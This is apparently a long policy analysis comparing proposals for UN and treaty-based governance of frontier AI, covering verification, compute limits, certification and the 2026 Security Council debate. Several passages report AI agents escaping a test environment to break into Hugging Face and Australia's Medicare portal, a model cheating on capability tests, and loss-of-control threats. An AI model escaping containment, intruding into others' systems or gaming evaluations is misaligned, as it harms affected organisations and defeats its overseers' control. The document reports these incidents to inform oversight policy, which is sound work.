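The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly consists of the Assembly's former presidents and has no authority over the current one. *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to the British House of Lords. The Council convened an expert panel on artificial general intelligence (AGI), chaired by Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a think tank on the future. The panel's members included Bengio (Glenn, 2025, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*). Its report came out in May 2025 (The Millennium Project, 2025, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*).

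The report calls for a special session of the Assembly and proposes four arrangements. An observatory would follow AGI research and warn governments early. An international certification system would identify good security practices and confirm that developers follow them. The third proposal is a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves the details to later protocols. It would define levels of risk and the response to each, from technical standards and licences to red lines that no developer may cross. Lastly, the UN would study whether it needs an AGI agency. The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* repeats the call for the convention and the study. It cites the Cold War as a reason for hope, because shared fear of a nuclear arms race led to agreements to manage it.

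Two months before the report, a letter to the Assembly's president described how an Assembly resolution could create a committee of willing states to draft a convention with separate parts on narrow AI and AGI, which could lead to a specialised agency (Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session*). *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020) had already proposed an AI organisation that would start as a forum for debate and gain regulatory powers as its support grew. Starting as a forum makes it easier for governments to join, but they may then decide not to give the organisation regulatory powers.

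A more basic difficulty is that AGI has no agreed legal definition. Glenn (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, describes early AGI as systems that equal or surpass human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks. A company could avoid the convention's strictest rules by arguing that its model does not fit this description because it still fails at some tasks people find easy. A convention based on training compute or specific dangerous abilities would leave less room for that argument.

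### Agreements that would limit training

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants states to stop companies from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until people know how to control it. MIRI published draft treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join.

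MIRI's draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. That ban is roughly a twentieth of what outside researchers estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, so it would stop new models well below the 2023 frontier, though people could go on using existing ones. The company in the earlier example, with its 100,000 chips, would reach the limit in

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 25,000 seconds, or about seven hours.

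Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep such chips in monitored facilities. If 16 chips run at the same speed as those in the example, they need

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15 × 0.4) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years,

to reach the limit. A cheat with one unregistered cluster would therefore get nowhere quickly. But if algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the same chips could do 243 times as much with each operation after five years. MIRI's draft tries to prevent this by also restricting research that would make training more efficient. A chip count cannot reveal such research, so inspectors would have to interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence.

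Members could demand inspections of suspicious sites. If a state seemed to be building superintelligence anyway, others could take protective measures, up to sabotage and military attacks on its AI hardware. The text presents its numbers as guesses that need further study. States would settle inspection details in later agreements, as the IAEA does with each country.

Several other proposals also aim to limit compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also describes Ramiah and colleagues' "Global Compute Pause Button", which would combine caps on compute with chip registries and licences that work offline. The same paper describes Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, under which states would verify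 each other and a developer's work would be paused only if audits found unacceptable risks.

Haydn Belfield's proposal for an IAEA and an NPT for AI combines national rules based on training compute, an international inspection agency, an agreement on secure chips, and a partnership in which the United States and its allies would develop frontier AI with companies. The partnership fits awkwardly with the other elements because China would have to accept inspectors from an agency whose leading supporters were also running a rival project.

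### Proposals from 2026

Accascina (2026) argues in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* that the UN deals with AI only after companies have released it. The UN publishes principles and assesses effects on society, but has no technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work. Britain and the United States test frontier models before release by agreement with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN members should not have the same assurance. He proposes a UN presence where companies train and test their models. He thinks developers have a reason to cooperate because they already use voluntary testing as evidence that they act responsibly.

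Some developers may agree. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised in September to give independent evaluators permanent, employee-level access. But a developer's agreement may not be enough. Earlier in the year, the US government used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic had to disable both, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. A UN team with members from Brazil and India could not have tested either model during that time, even if Anthropic had invited it.

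Government leaders made the most prominent proposal on 21 September, shortly before the Security Council's meeting on AI. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Finland's president launched the call with Norway's prime minister, and leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had signed it at the launch. Guterres endorsed the idea the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026).

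The call also asks companies to submit to mandatory testing before release and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess risks. It asks governments to share reports of serious incidents and to make trusted evaluation available in every region. Only governments can make a test mandatory, so the word is odd in a request to companies. "Enable verification" is weaker than "verify", because an institution could do it by training national inspectors or approving measuring equipment, without ever visiting a developer.

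Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the call specifies neither thresholds nor a legal form. This vagueness probably made it easier for leaders to sign. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* quotes two leaders' comments to Politico. Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, personally prefers something like the IAEA within the UN but wants to keep other options open, so that nobody rejects the idea merely because it belongs to the UN. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, looks to the G7 and G20 as more focused groups. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the response of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, welcomed the calls for coordination but demanded practical solutions.

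At the Security Council two days later, Bengio called for frontier AI to be licensed (Stanciuc 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). Companies would need permission before training or releasing a powerful model, much as a drug company needs approval for a medicine. The UN could not issue such licences under its present powers, but it could write the conditions for national regulators to apply. Trager and colleagues also propose certifying countries whose regulators apply the conditions properly.

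### The designs side by side

| Design | Functions | Legal basis | Members and decisions | Access | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, four bodies | Assess, set standards, share AI, do safety research | Left open | States, perhaps with companies and researchers; voting left open | From self-reports to inspections | Loss of access to AI or markets |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | Assess, discuss, list standards, build skills | Assembly decisions and voluntary funding | All UN members | None to private systems | None |
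| Trager and colleagues | Certify countries | An international organisation plus national trade laws | States that accept the standards | To a country's laws and regulators | Import bans and chip controls |
| Council of Presidents' panel | Monitor AGI, certify it, write a convention, study an agency | Assembly decisions, then a treaty | All UN members, then the treaty's parties | For the convention to settle | For the convention to settle |
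| MIRI's draft | Ban large training runs, control chips, restrict research | Treaty | Coalition led by the United States and China | Continuous monitoring and inspections on suspicion | Protective measures, up to force |
| Accascina | Evaluate models where companies develop them | UN technical staff, on the IAEA's example | All UN members benefit | Inside frontier developers | A developer goes without a useful credential |
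| September 2026 call | Set standards, enable verification, convene states | Left open | Open to all UN members; voting left open | "Sufficient access" for evaluators | A meeting of states |

Most of these designs cover functions in much more detail than voting, although voting could decide whether a finding is ever published. Suppose the certifying organisation concludes that American regulators do not enforce their own rules. If members decide by consensus, the United States can keep its certificate by objecting. If they decide by majority, rivals might revoke the certificate to gain a trade advantage. Technical staff could instead make and publish the finding, with members voting only on the trade measures. Governments that blocked a penalty would then have to explain why they disagreed with a public finding.

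### What a resolution could create

The General Assembly can instruct UN staff without anyone's permission. If the staff need to enter a building or use an unreleased model, the owner and the host state have to agree. A state can refuse unless it has ratified a treaty requiring access or the Security Council orders it to comply. The following results show which of these approvals each of the seven designs needs.

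| Design | A resolution alone | With consent | A treaty or the Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | The Commission, voluntary standards, a research institute | Model access, data-centre visits | Compulsory monitoring, control of chips |
| UN High-level Advisory Body on AI | All its bodies, if states and donors provide the money | Incident reports, private data | Only the agency that it postponed |
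| Trager and colleagues | Assessments of countries' published laws | Visits to national regulators | A duty to ban imports or exports |
| Council of Presidents' panel | The special session, observatory, agency study and drafting committee | Certification of developers | The convention and a specialised agency |
| MIRI's draft | Negotiations and a voluntary chip register | Trial inspections | The training ban and everything that enforces it |
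| Accascina | A technical office | Every evaluation inside a developer | A right to evaluate |
| September 2026 call | Standards, technical staff, emergency meetings | Checks at developers | An international duty to test before release |

Certification does better on this test than its ambitious goals suggest. A small UN office could compare every member's AI laws with an agreed standard and publish a list. Each country could then decide under its own law whether to restrict imports from countries that failed. Any restriction would still have to comply with that country's trade agreements, and an uncertified government could challenge it at the World Trade Organization. A common treaty would reduce that risk among its parties.

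The Assembly can also start the treaty process. In December 2019 it created a committee to draft a convention on cybercrime, and it adopted the text five years later. The convention needs 40 ratifications to take effect. Five years is a very long time in frontier AI. An AI convention with fewer provisions might be quicker, but an Assembly vote would still not oblige any state to ratify it.

An agency can begin as part of the UN and become independent later. In 1966 the General Assembly created the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) as a subsidiary organ. States then negotiated a constitution for it, and in 1985 it became a specialised agency with its own members and budget. An AI office could take the same route. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* explains that an intergovernmental organisation rests on an international agreement and has a will distinct from its members'. Until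 states conclude such an agreement for the AI office, the Assembly can abolish it by another resolution. But members can leave an independent agency, as the United States left UNIDO in 1996.

States hardly need a new institution for emergencies. Since 1950, the General Assembly has had a procedure for calling a special session within 24 hours if nine Security Council members or a majority of UN members request it, and no veto applies. A resolution could add AI triggers and name the officials who would brief the meeting. Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold is the hard part, because the answer can depend on how testers score cheating by the model, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol. An incident, such as an agent's escape into another country's systems, would be easier to confirm.

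The Security Council could impose parts of the stricter designs on every state at once. In resolution 1540, adopted unanimously under Chapter VII in 2004, it ordered all UN members to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups. The Council might similarly order every state to license large training runs. However, a committee monitors compliance with resolution 1540 mainly through national reports, not inspections. Each permanent member also agreed to the resolution partly because it constrained others more than itself, whereas a training limit would constrain the United States and China most.

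The military clause in MIRI's draft faces a legal obstacle that a treaty among some states could not remove. The UN Charter forbids the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and it prevails over other treaties. A coalition that bombed a data centre in a country outside the agreement would have to argue that an unfinished AI model amounted to an armed attack, which few governments would find persuasive.

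### One agency or several bodies

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) draws lessons from the history of environmental, trade and security institutions. A single agency has more political weight, avoids duplicated work and makes it harder for states to take an issue to whichever forum suits them. It is also cheaper for small countries, which cannot send AI specialists to many separate meetings. But a central institution can be slow and brittle, and states that create a badly designed one may find it very hard to replace.

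The investigations in Syria show the benefit of dividing mandates between organisations. When Russia's veto ended the joint investigation in 2017, OPCW members could give the task of identifying perpetrators to the OPCW itself. If one organisation under the Security Council had held every mandate, the veto would have ended all of the work. Separating scientists from inspectors also has an advantage, because a scientific panel that needs the agreement of the US and Chinese governments could quickly lose it if inspectors in the same organisation accused an American or Chinese company of lying.

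Supporters of a single agency can reply that separate bodies hide information from one another. An inspector who doesn't know that three countries have reported the same fault will look in the wrong place. Sharing incident files would largely solve this without putting the bodies under one director. The AI Panel, an inspection office and a standards committee could therefore stay separate, provided that one office receives all incident reports and passes them on.

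### Universal or limited membership

The United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power, so an agreement between them would achieve more than one among the other 191 UN members. A small group can also keep secrets and decide quickly. But governments tend to resent rules they had no part in writing. Ho and colleagues accept that urgent risks may need a small group of frontier states at first, but warn that it may be harder to enlist other countries later.

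The advisory body's figures partly explain that resentment. It looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. Those 118 countries can still suffer the harm. The case of Australia's Medicare portal showed that a country can be affected even if it trains no leading models. If a club limited training only on its members' territory, a developer could rent a data centre elsewhere.

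The IAEA's reserved board seats suggest a compromise for an AI body. Every state could join and receive findings, while a smaller council with seats reserved for the main computing powers supervised inspections. Inspectors would have to visit only a few countries at first. This arrangement might satisfy most governments, but it would not help if the United States objected to any UN role at all.

### Verifying states or companies

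Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify jurisdictions, for two reasons. First, police powers would stay with national regulators, who can search offices, demand documents and fine companies. No UN inspector is likely to get such powers soon. Second, the body would not need to see trade secrets, because it would examine the regulators' work. A government might also accept auditors in its ministry long before it accepted them in a data centre that serves its armed forces.

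However, good laws don't guarantee good practice. An auditor could have found every required rule in place in California in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. A government also has little reason to expose a company it considers a national asset, and its regulator may depend on what the company chooses to disclose. Accascina therefore wants to place UN specialists at the developers. There are also far fewer frontier developers than UN member states, so examining the developers directly could take fewer people.

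Auditors who assess states can narrow this gap by testing the regulator on real cases. They might choose five training runs at random, ask the regulator how it checked each declaration, and then visit one of the sites with the regulator's officials. The company would still deal mainly with its own government, but an auditor who found a false declaration would know that the regulator had missed it. The state would need to consent only once for the whole audit, and the auditors would not need a new agreement with every company.

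### Limiting development or only observing it

In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who campaigns for a treaty against superintelligence, argued in Persuasion that export controls and pre-release testing do not address the real danger. He expects companies to build systems that pursue their own aims and overpower national security agencies, and sees no technical way to keep such systems under control. If he is right, a UN body that only observed could document a disaster but not prevent it. Bengio's remarks to the Security Council lend the argument some support. He said that companies admit catastrophic risks but "offer no convincing technical solutions", and rejected their claim that competition forces them to continue.

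A limit would need very reliable verification, though. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that all the international proposals it reviews depend on technical mechanisms that are not yet good enough. A poorly verified limit might be worse than none, because honest developers would stop and a cheat would gain more from continuing. A limit would also mean forgoing medicines, research and economic growth, and poorer countries would bear some of that loss.

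A high limit on training compute is easier to check than a promise of safety, since inspectors only have to find large training runs, not judge what a model might do. Satellites can detect the site of a 10^26 FLOP run, but better algorithms would soon let developers reach the same capability while staying below the limit. The 10^24 FLOP limit in MIRI's draft would remain effective for longer, but satellites would miss the much smaller site of such a run. The draft therefore also restricts chips and research, and governments would find those restrictions the most intrusive part of it.

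Under a conditional agreement, states would observe training at first and agree in advance which finding would trigger a pause, such as an agent escaping its developer's network and copying itself to other machines. They would not have to decide now whether to stop training. In the meantime, an observing body created by resolution could test the measurements. But the agreement would protect people only if the pause began without further negotiation, so the United States and China would have to commit before either knew whose company would trigger it.

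## Whether the states that matter would take part

Neither the United States nor China has publicly offered to bind itself in advance to a pause, or to the findings of any international AI body. The American government opposes any such body. China wants stronger international rules, but has not publicly offered to let foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

### What each absence would cost

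According to the AI Panel, 75 percent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. A verification scheme could therefore cover at most 85 percent of that power if only China stayed out, and at most 25 percent if only the United States did.

If the United States stayed out, inspection would suffer most, because most of the buildings and staff are there. The AI Panel could still assess released models, victims could still report incidents, and countries where American companies sell could still apply a test standard to them by law.

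American companies also run large data centres in countries such as Norway and the United Arab Emirates. Those governments could make inspection a condition of the building permit. But the chips inside are designed by American companies and subject to American export rules, so the US government could threaten to stop supplying a host that admitted inspectors against US wishes.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

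France held the Security Council's presidency in September, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired a meeting on "Artificial Intelligence and International Security". The Council had already met on AI in 2023, when China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and in 2024, when the US Secretary of State presided, according to Arab News. This time the Council heard from the heads of three AI companies and from Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the AI Panel.

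Bengio called the dangers of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control "real and imminent". Dario Amodei of Anthropic also warned of misuse and loss of control. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face had been the victim of OpenAI's agents in July, worried more about "asymmetry", meaning that only a few companies or countries would have powerful AI.

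The table sorts their requests by function, using Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for licensing, Stanciuc's report.

| Speaker | Standards | Incident reporting | Checks on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio | A common definition of an AI incident, and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | A shared reporting mechanism | Licences for frontier AI |
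| Altman | Common ways to measure capabilities and assess risks | Fast reporting and classification, and secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities | No international check, though companies should have evidence of safety before they build |
| Amodei | Common tests for misuse and loss of control | Notification of incidents that matter for global security | Systems that let states assess frontier models and verify commitments |
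| Delangue | Stronger global rules on monitoring and disclosure | Compulsory sharing of full agent traces, the records of what an agent did | Outsiders could study the traces themselves |

All four asked for some form of incident reporting, so it is the obvious place for a UN body to start. Only Amodei explicitly asked for verification between states. He also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

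The executives have commercial interests in what they proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford expensive compulsory tests more easily than a small rival can, and Delangue, whose company hosts open models, told the Council that wider use of open-source AI would spread power more evenly. The companies could act on some of these ideas without waiting for governments. OpenAI could send the UN a summary of every serious incident now, leaving out only what export rules or security require it to withhold.

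Delangue also told the Council that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). This example strengthens the case for open models, though the same lack of restrictions would help an attacker.

The meeting was a briefing, so the Council had no resolution to vote on, but the American answer to the speakers suggests how a vote would have gone.

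### The American refusal

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by the Center on International Cooperation. The day before, President Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and that his government would watch it through the Department of Justice.

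One of Kratsios's two reasons was democratic. Americans' elected representatives would regulate on their behalf, and other governments should do the same for their own people (MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*). This is a serious argument against a world regulator, but a much weaker one against a body that only checks AI systems and publishes its findings. Australians also elect a parliament, but it had no say over the OpenAI agent that entered their Medicare portal.

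His other reason was that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", so he wanted the UN to focus on sharing good practice to help countries build their own skills. That reasoning would support giving the UN technical staff who can test models, since most governments have no such staff.

The United States does not object to testing itself. Kratsios said that his government had worked with frontier developers to evaluate new models, and Britain's foreign secretary told the same meeting that the British AI Security Institute works "hand in glove" with the Americans (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Washington has also agreed to an incident channel with China. But it refuses to accept a universal institution that might acquire authority over American companies. It let resolution 79/325 pass in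 2025 but voted against the AI Panel's members in February 2026, so it now opposes even a body without that authority.

### China's support, and what it leaves open

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He said technology giants should "subject themselves to regulation by law and oversight by the public", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. He also attacked "certain major Powers" for using monopoly to keep their lead, and warned that rival blocs would produce incompatible technical standards. Most of the audience would have understood this as a complaint about American chip export controls.

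China risks little by supporting global governance while the United States blocks it. Letting a foreign team count the chips in one Chinese data centre, even as a trial, would be better evidence of China's commitment. China already regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content, but its own officials enforce those rules, so they do not show whether it would accept foreign inspection.

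In July 2026 China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization, a year after Premier Li Qiang proposed it at a conference in Shanghai. The proposal covered joint innovation, help for countries with little AI of their own, and coordination of rules and technical standards, but not inspections. Such an organisation could attract governments that want models, training and cheap computing more than audits. It could also give China a second forum for promoting its standards if the UN's process stalls. But the organisation's rules can bind only the states that join, and the United States is very unlikely to join.

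### France, Britain, the EU and the Group of 77

Barrot compared AI with the atom, which he said the world had also had to regulate to benefit from it. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Council he agreed with the companies that preventing disaster could not be left to them. He asked for rigorous testing, for governments to be able to see what developers are doing, and for stronger defences against AI-enabled attacks.

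Britain would rather pursue this through the G20, a group of large economies that it chairs in 2027, than through the UN. On 30 November Andy Burnham, the prime minister, proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails. Humans would be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts would check how developers manage those risks, and AI would stay out of the hands of bad actors (10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*). Burnham also offered other countries the AI Security Institute's expertise. The third guardrail amounts to verification if the experts have guaranteed access, but he has not said who would guarantee it.

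The European Union wants the UN to have a larger role. António Costa, who chairs the meetings of its national leaders, told the Assembly that the UN should play a "central role" in setting global standards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU calls for global AI rules and UN reform amid rising conflicts* (2026). On 1 December several EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety. Hungary had already proposed placing outside evaluators in the laboratories that develop advanced models (UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*). The EU is better placed than most to act on these proposals, because developers that want European customers must already comply with its AI Act.

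The developing countries in the Group of 77 have different priorities. When the Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq, speaking for the group, asked for "full inclusion of developing countries", named sovereignty as one of the group's principles, and called for much more help in building skills. It added that the group's flexibility in the negotiations did not mean it had given up these demands (United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*). Many of these countries might take little interest in a verification office that asked them to file reports and offered them nothing in return. The principle of sovereignty that protects poor countries from unwanted rules would also let the United States and China refuse inspections of their data centres.

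### The Russian draft

In November 2026 Russia put a resolution before the Second Committee, the General Assembly's economic and development committee, in which all 193 members sit. By its title, the resolution supports the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release summarised in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give 42 abstentions and date the vote to 24 November, the day before the press release.

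The 13-point draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI in development, and calls for protecting human rights throughout an AI system's life. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), an account from Russian state media, adds that the draft opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations and seeks wider access for developing nations. Neither the UN's summary nor Sputnik's account mentions testing, inspection or incident reports.

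Western governments objected mostly to the process. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact, before states had discussed the substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand also called their objections mainly procedural, and Britain said the vote itself showed a lack of consensus. The United States objected to the content, saying that the text favoured particular technologies and approaches. Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against it.

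Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, dismissed these reasons as pretexts for delay, and Russia denied that the text would duplicate existing work. The procedural objection is stronger than he allowed, because if one group of states can write its priorities into a resolution a year before the review, the others will arrive at the review already angry. But the opponents did not propose an alternative text that would have given developing countries what they wanted from the draft.

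72news, a Russian news site, lists Brazil, India and China among the supporters. Not all the supporters were satisfied. Mexico voted in favour but asked states to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given to the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the second Global Dialogue.

The text received 79 votes in favour and 57 against, but who wrote it, and whether they had consulted the other states, seems to have mattered more than states' views on global AI governance. Norway voted no, although its prime minister had helped to launch the September call for control of frontier models. In February only two states had opposed the AI Panel's members. Russia's own interest in control is limited, since its ambassador has said that he sees no reason for further restrictions on military AI.

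The numbers do matter for anyone who hopes to found a verification office by majority vote. Paying for the office from the UN budget would take two-thirds, and in November the share was

79 ÷ (79 + 57) ≈ 58 percent.

To reach two-thirds, the supporters would have had to win over 12 opponents, or persuade 35 of the 47 abstainers to vote yes, without losing any of their existing votes. The EU's 27 members alone could have made up the difference.

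The full Assembly had not voted on the draft by the end of November and was due to take it up in December. It usually confirms what a committee has approved, because the same states sit in both.

### Starting with everyone

The best argument for a universal body is that the Assembly can create it while the United States still refuses to take part. Staff could agree on forms, train national officials and practise in a few willing countries. If the United States then decided to join after a much worse incident than the Hugging Face attack, governments would not have to spend two years negotiating salaries and seats.

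However, an office that goes years without access to the main developers may gain a reputation for weak reports. Governments that dislike it could cite its record as proof that verification does not work. The office would have to avoid claiming more than it had checked. It should probably start with incident notices, which could be useful to Australia or Zambia from the office's first month.

The Assembly might also spend its time on symbolic disputes, as it partly did in November, which is a good reason to choose the sponsors carefully. Costa Rica and Spain got resolution 79/325 through without a vote in 2025, and both the Group of 77 and the EU spoke in support of it. A small country from each side would be a safer pair of sponsors for a verification text than any permanent member of the Security Council.

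### Starting with a few capable states

Supporters of a smaller group can say that testing skills are scarce and already concentrated in the institutes of a few countries. Those institutes could agree on a protocol and run joint tests within months, without first settling how 193 states should be represented.

The United States, the most capable state, refuses to take part. Britain, France, Japan and Canada have good testers, but without the United States they could test only what American companies chose to show them. The G20 is more promising than a group of allies because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country could remove verification from the Manchester Compact.

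An agreement between the United States and China alone would be the quickest way to get inspections where they matter most. But each government would have reasons not to tell other countries about its companies' embarrassing incidents, and the countries whose hospitals or ministries had been affected would have no say in the arrangement.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows one way to combine a small start with wide membership. It was open to all, but only 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed it at first. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals.

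For an AI treaty, the share of computing power required for it to take effect would determine which states had to join. With a threshold of two-thirds, the treaty could start without China but not without the United States. Any threshold above 85 percent would require both. Each would then know that it would not be bound while its rival stayed free, which is probably the first assurance either would want. But either could also stop the treaty from starting, as the holdouts have done with the nuclear test ban.

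### What could bring in reluctant states

The Montreal Protocol also gave countries incentives to join. Parties had to stop importing the chemicals it controlled from countries outside it, and in 1990 they set up a fund to help poorer members switch to substitutes. The fund had up to $240 million for its first three years, of which $80 million depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and every UN member eventually ratified.

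Money would probably help persuade developing countries to take part in an AI body, much as it did with the ozone treaty. A fund could pay for travel to meetings, staff at national contact points and tests of models in local languages. Zambia's abstention suggests that even a modest sum, secured in advance, might change some votes. Money would not persuade the United States or China. The ozone treaty was easier because the American government wanted it and chemical companies could sell the substitutes.

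Reciprocity is the more realistic incentive for the two large powers, the United States and China. Each distrusts the other's statements, and inspections could let it check some of them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to such an exchange in a 1987 treaty that banned a class of missiles. American inspectors lived beside a missile plant at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. Both governments admitted people they assumed to be gathering intelligence, because they gained the same right in return. The United States and China also both accept inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, so neither objects on principle to foreign inspectors.

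The comparison is imperfect because an inspector at the gate can measure a missile without learning how its guidance works, whereas inspecting a training run might reveal its most valuable part. The United States, which Trump says is ahead "by a lot", also has more to lose from disclosure than a country that is catching up. A first exchange would therefore have to be narrow, perhaps limited to counting chips at one site in each country.

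Chips could be part of a bargain. China wants American export controls lifted, and the United States wants to know what Chinese developers do with advanced chips. The United States could sell a limited number to data centres that accept location checks and regular counts. Many American officials would oppose this because they see the controls as a way to keep the lead, not as something to trade. China might also decide it doesn't need the deal because its own chips will soon be good enough and come without conditions.

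Early warnings are harder to use as an incentive. A UN office would do better to send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve fuller analysis and technical help for members. If it alerted only states that file reports themselves, a hospital in a non-member country might be attacked through a fault the office already knew about, and the attack could spread from there.

American companies may be the most effective advocates. Altman and Amodei both asked the Security Council for common standards, and a developer that faces different tests in Brussels, London, Tokyo and Delhi has a financial reason to prefer a single test. Companies could press Congress for a law that recognises an international test, which would be consistent with Kratsios's point that Americans should regulate Americans. A treaty would be harder, because two-thirds of the senators voting must support it. In 1999 the Senate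 rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48.

Limiting the body to a narrow subject might also overcome the American objection. In September 2025, Trump told the Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons with an "AI verification system". He was proposing to use AI for verification rather than to verify AI systems themselves. Still, a government that wants to detect forbidden biological work has an interest in knowing which models make that work easier, and Amodei's proposed ban would fall under the same subject.

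### The dates ahead

| Date | Event | What it could settle |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Assembly takes up the Russian draft, and the G20 meets in Miami | How divided states are before the talks of 2027 begin; first discussion of the British institute's proposed standards |
| January 2027 | A new Secretary-General takes office | Whether the UN's leadership keeps pressing for Guterres's AI Risk Management Framework |
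| 2027 | Britain chairs the G20 | The Manchester Compact |
| May 2027 | Second Global Dialogue, New York | The priorities on which governments agree |
| September 2027 to September 2028 | The Assembly's 82nd session | The review of the Global Digital Compact, and the future of the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue |

The "common understandings" that the co-chairs of the second Global Dialogue must look for would have no legal force, but national officials could cite them when drafting laws. They would also be the first list of AI governance priorities that all UN members had negotiated since the AI Panel was founded. The United States, the largest AI power, can keep out anything that sounds like oversight if the co-chairs insist on consensus. Recording only what most governments support may produce a bolder list, but the United States will not feel obliged to follow it.

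A definition of an AI incident looks like the most achievable item. All four speakers at the Security Council asked for incident reporting, and the United States and China have agreed to exchange alerts. A shared form would also help governments build their own capacity, as Kratsios said the UN should do. Inspection is much less likely to be on the list in May, but the co-chairs could still ask for a study of trial inspections in willing countries, which would need no concession from any others.

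At the review, the Assembly can keep the AI Panel and the Global Dialogue as they are, change their mandates or end them. It has fixed the place and date of only the first two Global Dialogues. The AI Panel members' three-year terms run until February 2029, so the Assembly would have time to replace the Panel with something stronger before those terms end. It could also drop the military exclusion, let the Panel commission research, or add a separate office to receive incident reports. Each of these changes could lose votes that a plain renewal would win, so supporters would have to count votes beforehand.

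Guterres wanted his framework within a year of the November 2026 summit in Barbados. That deadline falls about two months into the 82nd session, when he will no longer be in office to defend it. Trump will be president for the whole session, which ends four months before his term does in January 2029.
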